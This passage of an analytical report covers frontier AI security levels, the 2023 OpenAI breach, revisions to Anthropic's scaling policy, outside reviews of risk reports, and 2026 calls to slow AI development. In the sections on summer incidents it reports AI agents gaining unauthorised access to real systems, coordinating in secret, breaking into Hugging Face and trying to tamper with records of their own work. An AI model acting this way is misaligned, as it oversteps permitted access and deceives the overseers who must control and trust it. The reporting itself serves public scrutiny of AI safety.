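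This would help with security too, but proving that a system is safe from attackers is harder. Engineers can estimate how often a part fails by testing thousands of copies. An attacker looks for a weakness that the tests missed and, if the attack works, tells others.

### Since the arrival of AI agents

The large practitioner studies date from 2020 to 2023, before companies widely deployed AI agents, which can read documents, use software and act for their users. The studies' figures may not describe practice in late 2026. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is more recent but adds little evidence about current practice. It includes a survey of only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity.

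Kakkad and colleagues found that people with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. That fits the earlier studies, but the contrast is weak. If there were no real link, a result at least as strong would occur by chance 3.5 per cent of the time for work experience in security and 5.6 per cent for work experience in machine learning. These figures fall just either side of the conventional 5 per cent threshold for significance, and with 12 people, one different answer could have changed which result was significant.

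Agents have weakened the most common excuse for doing nothing. In 2022, practitioners who dismissed evasion and poisoning most often said that outsiders could not reach their data. But an agent that reads incoming email takes input from anyone who knows the address, so a stranger can hide instructions in a message and hope the agent follows them. A successful attack can also do more damage, since an agent might forward private files or make a payment, while a spam filter that makes a mistake lets through an unwanted message.

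## Security and safety commitments at frontier AI companies

Many of the practitioners who left their systems undefended had never heard of the attacks or could not afford to prepare for them. Neither excuse applies to the leaders of frontier companies, since several have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe and their companies spend billions of dollars a year. The companies have also put promises in writing, so outsiders can track what happened to those promises.

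### Why stolen weights would undo other precautions

A company can filter requests to its model, watch for misuse, and release the model slowly or not at all. These precautions work only while the model runs on computers the company controls. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without filters or monitoring, and could train it further until it stopped refusing dangerous requests. They could also continue this work even if the company decided to pause its own.

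In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level (SL) for each. A system at a given level should be able to stop that class of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
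| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

Some of the advice from Nevo and colleagues was basic, such as keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. The speaker noted that companies do not publicly state which security level they have reached.

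RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft published in 2026, tries to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres that still let researchers work productively. Security measures cost money, and each extra approval or isolated network also slows researchers' experiments.

### The intrusion at OpenAI

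In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's AI. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board that April, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from the New York Times. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) says the executives kept it quiet because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that they also did not tell the police, because they did not believe the hacker had links to a foreign government.

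Both reasons concern harm to somebody other than the public. If design details can help a rival or a hostile state build a stronger model, the theft mattered even though no customer lost anything. A later RAND report extended the five levels to knowledge of this kind, which is much harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, warned the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He said the warning was part of the reason, but OpenAI disputed both this and his description of its security. Outsiders can't settle who was right. In the week the intrusion became public, an engineer also found that ChatGPT's Mac application stored users' conversations unencrypted, an elementary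 flaw that OpenAI fixed quickly. Fortune (2024) reported both the flaw and the earlier intrusion.

### Anthropic's third safety level

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL), whose numbers do not correspond to those of RAND's levels. It first applied the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, though it had not established that it was. ASL-3 included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger protection for the model's weights. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 described temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, fake weights to catch intruders, and sweeps of its offices for surveillance devices (Anthropic, 2026).

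Eight days before the announcement, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats its security standard covered by changing a footnote. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also excluded sophisticated insiders working for themselves, and any insider whom a state had compromised. Its definitions excluded even ordinary employees if their jobs gave them access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, welcomed the new safeguards but objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

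In the changelog for the new version, Anthropic argued that a biological catastrophe would most likely involve many people using a model without safeguards, and that a method of bypassing the filters was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. It added that only a few employees could steal the weights. The first argument is reasonable as a comparison of likelihoods, but it is a poor reason to exclude such employees from the threats Anthropic's third level covers, because a single employee who put the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards. The change also meant that this level did not cover some of the insiders whom RAND's third level is supposed to stop.

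By 2026 Anthropic's plans again covered threats from insiders. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises to keep central records of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. It recommends that once AI can automate AI research, the whole industry should have security roughly equal to SL4, and controls that bind even a company's chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet that recommendation on its own, but it does promise to fund ambitious research on security, and it had started those projects by April.

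Events that summer showed that containing a model can be as hard as preventing its theft. In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside contractor's test environment, which should have been closed, was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents both to this failure of operational security and to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had earlier written to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, but it later walked back that letter.

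### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. A framework is a set of if-then promises. In the case of biological weapons, it works roughly like this:

1. The company sets a capability threshold, for example that a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a weapon capable of mass casualties.
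2. It tests each new model to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold or come close.
3. If so, the company must have certain safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection for the weights.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, it holds the model back or stops training.

The fourth step makes the other three effective. It would also let a company prepare for a hard takeoff without believing one will happen, because the demanding measures apply only if the capability appears.

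In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They promised to define which risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that limit. The commitments were voluntary, each company set its own limits, and several missed the deadline. Still, the companies had agreed in writing to stop in some circumstances, which the AI scientists of 2009 had not discussed asking anyone to do.

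The second step was the hardest in practice. Anthropic (2026) explained in announcing version 3.0 of its policy that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial would be more informative, but by the time one finished, the company had more powerful models. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty about the risk was not enough to persuade other companies or governments to do the same.

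### One policy through its versions

Anthropic records the changes to its policy, with reasons, in more detail than most companies. The table lists the main ones.

| Version | Added | Loosened or dropped | Anthropic's reason for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safety levels, and a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Full tests every six months instead of three; a model's ability to copy itself and survive no longer triggers stricter safeguards | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones; that ability, at the level first set, did not need ASL-3 |
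| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes | The promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | Protection against sophisticated insiders under ASL-3 | Few employees could steal weights, and misuse by users was likelier |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Public risk reports, safety roadmaps, and outside review in some cases | The promise to hold back whatever competitors do | A pause by one company could leave the least careful ones in front |
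| 3.2, April 2026 | A trust that oversees Anthropic can demand outside review and approves the reviewers | | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must say publicly when it has cut something from a risk report | Full reports go to at least 200 employees, not to all staff with ordinary clearance | Some of the information is too sensitive for a growing company |

Some of these changes were sensible corrections. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one set of tests three days late and omitted some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It disclosed both lapses, judged that they posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not rush.

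The timing of Anthropic's revisions is harder to defend. Its promise to define the next level's tests would have come due when it first applied ASL-3, and it dropped the promise two months before that. It narrowed the security standard in the week before it had to comply. By Anthropic's account, it made the February 2026 rewrite before reaching levels whose requirements might be impossible for a single company to meet. Each revision had a plausible reason, but a promise gives others little assurance if the company rewrites it just before it takes effect.

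The threshold for automated research shows how hard such promises are to write. Version 3.0 set it at AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers, and version 3.1 specified the progress of AI. Version 3.4 added that steady progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

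"Double the rate" is a demanding standard. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two years of growth into one, making effective compute grow 81-fold (9 × 9). METR's plausible range for the speedup at Anthropic this autumn, 1.3 to 3 times, includes values below and above a doubling.

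### Who goes first

The largest change in version 3.0 was the loss of the unconditional promise. Anthropic argues that the danger depends on the whole industry. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, it says, the careless ones set the pace and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted by PC Gamer. Other companies had already taken similar positions. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google's 2025 framework made its adoption of some measures depend on whether others adopted them.

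Anthropic's remaining promise covers two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level is being careful, it will match their caution. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race with even one careless rival, which is the situation its argument describes. It says it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

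Anthropic also defends the change by arguing that earlier versions, which listed specific controls for future models, were too rigid, since nobody knows years in advance which tests or safeguards will matter. Version 3 instead calls for a strong argument that a model is safe. Unlike a checklist, an argument can take account of new evidence, but it also gives more discretion to whoever judges it, usually the chief executive and another senior official. The board and the trust must also approve if the argument relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous.

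GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice. GovAI values the new reports, although they still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic gave up a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Earlier versions reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers did not follow similar rules, so Anthropic arguably broke no promise, though many people had understood the commitment as firmer.

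The quarrel resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed the rewritten policy, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on automated research as signs that Anthropic was behaving like any other company in a race. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for everyone, and he argues that this works far better for a company in the lead. As evidence, he lists sacrifices Anthropic has made, including supporting a Californian safety law when regulation was unpopular, applying strict biological filters, and delaying the release of the Mythos model. He concedes that Anthropic has made some mistakes.

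Some evidence supports his view. Other companies did copy the first framework, some adopted similar biological filters, and California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish such frameworks. But competitors may also follow Anthropic when it loosens its rules, as GovAI fears.

The argument about racing, which formal models of competition partly support, also applies to some precautions less than others. A company may lose its lead by pausing, but protecting its weights helps it keep that lead, since theft is one of the quickest ways for a rival to catch up. Security does slow research, and no company can reach SL5 alone. Even so, the risk that others will get ahead is a much weaker excuse for leaving insider threats out of security commitments than for refusing to pause.

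### Grading the companies from outside

Because the companies write, apply and revise their own rules, outsiders have tried to assess them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that in 2023 called for a pause in AI training, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Eight independent experts then used this evidence to grade eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, C+. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

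Google DeepMind had complained that an earlier edition left out some of its safety work. This is a limitation, because experts who depend on disclosures may end up grading how well a company describes its precautions. The institute also campaigns for slower development and chooses the panel, so its choice of indicators reflects its concerns. The grades for each area are more useful than the ranking, because an overall grade can hide the most important result. On the usual American scale, a company with a B in five areas and an F in the sixth averages 2.5, slightly better than a C+.

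In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research, and Anthropic prepared changes in response. Anthropic's next report, in August, raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that the company also disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed for eleven months. A safeguard that a framework requires can therefore be missing even though no one decided to break the rule.

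Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that their known misalignment would probably do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It adds that monitoring and other barriers would probably catch much of the rest. METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

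They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their verdict is reassuring about July, but it is worrying for the future because it depends on what models can't do and will no longer hold once they can. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic publishes these reports three to six months apart, so in a hard takeoff the assurance might expire before the next one.

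METR's verdict has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. A few weeks later, METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk in July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So far, outsiders have had to rely either on reviewers who saw little but could publish everything, or on reviewers who saw a great deal but could not show most of their best evidence, as in METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic.

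Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that checking companies' claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to verify or disprove and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants companies and investigators to publish the underlying evidence, so that rivals can copy safeguards that work, outside scientists can judge the risk, and everyone can see whether an evaluator has been too friendly. She also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents, without waiting for their competitors to agree.

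## The 2026 calls from AI company staff to slow down

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to hold back dangerous models, arguing that a company that stops alone may just let careless rivals take the lead. In July more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked the US government for help so that the whole industry could slow down together if it needed to. In September several chief executives backed a slowdown. By early December the companies had delayed some of their work, but no law or agreement limited how fast they could develop AI.

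### The July letter

In a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it. They asked the US government to back an international effort on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

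The staff asked for "the option to buy time" rather than a pause. They said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody can slow everyone at once. Without a way to check that rivals had also stopped, a pause would depend on trust. The tools to coordinate and check a pause would therefore have to exist before anyone could sensibly agree to one.

*Pacing the Frontier* launched on 28 July with 1,134 signatories, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The number soon reached 1,171, and a later copy lists 1,386. The signatories included senior leaders such as Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei, at least, could have slowed his own company without asking anyone.

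The narrow request let people with different views sign the letter. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted everyone to coordinate to slow it. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, agreed about the problem but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. That could matter in this field. A year earlier, a doctoral student had told interviewers that talking about an intelligence explosion risked ridicule.

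The letter is weaker evidence about what most staff think, because nobody published how many employees read it and declined to sign. The support for its factual claims is also uneven. Fist, Khan and colleagues concluded in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that there was empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that its effect on the pace of AI progress was less clear.

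### Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed

An accident in July made the worry about control more concrete. OpenAI had assigned computer-security tests to about 1,200 internal agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their own work.

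On 4 September a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to stop waiting for governments and to negotiate among themselves a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders would verify. The signatories still wanted government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

Four days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and accused both of "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was done under, though he did not dismiss it as fake. In *AI researchers say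 industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Chivers (2026) reports Coxon's view that Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible company.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he did not stand to profit from making the company's technology sound powerful. This removes the usual reason to distrust AI company staff who call their products world-changing, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

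Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that such replies were more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger's estimate is more than twice the 5 per cent that the median AI researcher gave in 2023, even though that figure covered the next hundred years and included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

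Paul Christiano, whose economic test is among the best-known definitions of a slow takeoff, spoke out the same week. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano did not put a number on "meaningful" there, so his statement can't be compared directly with Hubinger's. But it concerned the near future, whereas most respondents to the older surveys had thought these dangers were decades away.

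At the end of September, the non-profit Palisade Research released video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In one, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called this "ridiculously high". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report, also quotes Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, who described the companies as racing "kind of blindfolded". Well over a third of respondents in the 2023 survey had also put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, but it was new for people to say such things on camera while working for the companies concerned.

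### Amodei's September essay

On the weekend after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident, which had convinced him that a group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

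The evidence for the first reason varies by company. METR later found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, but Google reported no significant acceleration at DeepMind. The botnet is a guess about the future, but it is easier to check than most because the period Amodei named ends in September 2027.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where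 competition law might forbid such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said that "pacing does not mean halting". He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed a pause, because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive people in any sophisticated way. Studying their alignment to prepare for later systems, he thought, would have been like studying human psychology through bacteria. But he argued in 2026 that researchers would have something useful to study if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities.

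That is a fair argument about alignment research, but it doesn't apply to every precaution. Companies could have used extra time in 2023 to protect model weights, train outside evaluators or work out how to verify an agreement, none of which required a dangerous model.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already favoured slower development at the World Economic Forum in January, though both doubted that an international agreement was feasible. The paper encourages companies to engage with the details of coordination, which Amodei's essay began to do.

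### The case in the September paper

In late September, 22 researchers published a fuller argument for preparing in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, and Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They expected AI to automate most AI research and development within a few years, "and possibly all of it".

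Chan and colleagues first estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of research tasks, AI used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to a day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would match the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. These estimates assume that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than the systems they examined.

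They then estimate how much faster such a workforce could make progress. Their starting point is a doubling of software efficiency every 4.5 months. On the average of three published estimates of the returns to research effort, each further doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software would be 512 times as efficient, and progress would be more than ten times as fast as before.

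This calculation starts from the point where AI has fully automated the research, leaves out shortages of data and computing power, and holds only if returns stay high. For two of the three estimates, the 90 per cent range includes values at which progress would slow down instead of speeding up. The estimates may be too high because companies were also adding computers rapidly in the years studied, so some gains that researchers credited to software may have depended on the new hardware. They may also be too low, because they mostly omit improvements that companies make after the initial training. Chan and colleagues discuss these problems and call the evidence preliminary.

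A shortage of data might also make progress uneven. According to one projection they cite, the supply of text on the internet will not grow fast enough to sustain even the current pace beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn by making attempts and checking the results. An AI system can similarly test whether a change to a training program helps. Biology often requires slow and expensive experiments, so sudden, rapid progress in AI research might not bring equally sudden progress in medicine.

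The same difference in speed could be dangerous. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to patients. Chan and colleagues also worry that people would lose the expertise needed to supervise AI research as they did less of it, and that a state or company could turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one. They want governments to require standard reports on automated research, prepare ways to control its pace, and have emergency plans ready before an explosion begins.

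Eric Horvitz, who convened the 2009 Asilomar panel, and Sheila McIlraith, who served on it, are also among the 22 authors. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, and one of its subgroups wanted scientists to reassure the public. Chan and colleagues want governments to treat preparation as urgent. The two positions differ more in tone than in logic, since people can prepare for something they think unlikely.

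The paper also doesn't show that Horvitz or McIlraith changed their minds. The panel reported only a collective opinion, and 22 co-authors can agree that something is possible while disagreeing about how likely it is. The change in the evidence is much clearer. In 2009 no machine came close to doing AI research, while by May 2026 AI was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved. Some panel members had wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", but Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that a precise one is still a task for future work.

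### The survey reported in November

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The original survey doesn't turn up in searches, so its sample, wording and response rate can't be checked, and the figure deserves little weight.

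If the sample were good, the result would be important, because in 2023 only 35 per cent of respondents to the AI Impacts survey preferred a slower pace. But that question was about AI in general. A question about frontier companies, asked weeks after Coxon's resignation, might have produced a majority even if few people had changed their minds. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two very different policies.

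The evidence about the American public is better. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

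### November's proposals and the doubts about release

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. "Many" is imprecise, and alarmed employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist, so the report can't show what a typical employee thinks. But neither company denied the report. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

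Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse but would not slow an intelligence explosion, which would begin with models that companies use internally. Anthropic said more generally that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

At the end of the month, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

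His proposals also included government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Such a wait could greatly slow a hard takeoff. In the earlier example, each doubling of capability takes half as long as the last, and ten fit into 24 months. If every doubling produced a model that had to wait 90 days, and all work stopped in the meantime, the nine waits between doublings would add about 27 months. In practice the company would keep working with its older model and lose less time, but the pace of progress could increase only once every three months.

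The rule's effect would depend a lot on what counts as "much stronger". A company that improved its model in many small steps might never trigger the wait, unless the rule measured the total gain since the last wait.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The worry is reasonable, because large companies can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones. Chan and colleagues raise a more serious version, that a government could slow research at every company except one it favours.

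Parts of Amodei's proposal fit the charge poorly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and rejects the idea that following the law should shield a company from liability for harm. A company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would more naturally ask for the opposite.

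Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace, even if his concern is sincere. Anthropic was ahead, had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead. Amodei's essay gives some support to this objection, since he promised that coordinated pacing would work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

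But self-interest cannot easily explain the whole movement. Staff at Meta and other companies also signed the July letter, and Coxon gave up his shares. Companies that are behind might also want the leader to slow down so they can catch up, but if a motive can be found for every company, motives don't help much in judging the proposal. It is more useful to ask whether the rules would bind the company that proposed them and whether someone else would enforce them.

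China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei's plan gave China some grounds for saying so, because he wanted to cooperate with China on safety but also to keep American export controls and the United States' lead. President Trump resisted a slowdown because he suspected that China might gain an advantage. An expert quoted by CNA (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

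Others thought the proposals were too weak. At a DealBook panel in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). I think this objection is weak against a short pause, because only a few companies have enough computers to train a frontier model and large data centres are hard to hide. It would get stronger over the years as better algorithms let smaller groups train equally capable systems.

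### Whether the companies slowed down

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, accused the companies of exaggerating how much they depended on one another's cooperation. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down," he told Reuters. He thought that by "pacing the frontier" they meant only that they would not speed up a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models in September, the same month their chief executives called for restraint.

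Mowshowitz also criticizes Amodei's "race to the top". Amodei denies that the phrase means building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, but acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running both races, and thinks its safety standard is far too low to justify this.

The table compares the main requests with what had happened by early December.

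| Request | Action so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| International tools for pacing automated research (July letter) | The White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China | An agreement to slow down and a proven way to verify it |
| Evaluators inside every frontier company (Amodei, September) | Anthropic began working with them, and a White House accord advocated similar steps | A legal duty on other companies |
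| Speed limits on recursive self-improvement (Amodei, November) | Anthropic took what Amodei called first steps towards following his principles | A federal law |
| A pause in frontier training (Hendrycks, November) | OpenAI and Anthropic slowed or delayed some training | A general pause |

The delays are real concessions, but outsiders cannot easily tell how large they are. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay at Anthropic on 30 November, and OpenAI announced in late September that it was holding back a model more powerful than those it had just launched. Outsiders would need to know a company's original schedule to measure how much it gives up by delaying. A delay in release may also leave research inside the company unaffected.

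Still, these delays, like the slower training after the summer's incidents, are evidence against the claim that no company can slow down until its rivals do, which gives Irving some support. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had shown that it would accept a delay long enough to lose its position. If a company let embedded evaluators publish their findings, they could help settle such questions, because they could see the company's plans before it changed them.

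## Explanations for the slow adoption of precautions

Company leaders usually say they are reluctant to slow down because of their rivals. But competition can't explain everything. The scientists who met at Asilomar in 2009 and the freelancers who left their models undefended were not racing anyone to build superintelligence. Some writers think researchers had good reason to doubt the danger, while others blame the profession's defensiveness, its dependence on benchmarks or its weak safety habits.

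### Reasonable doubt

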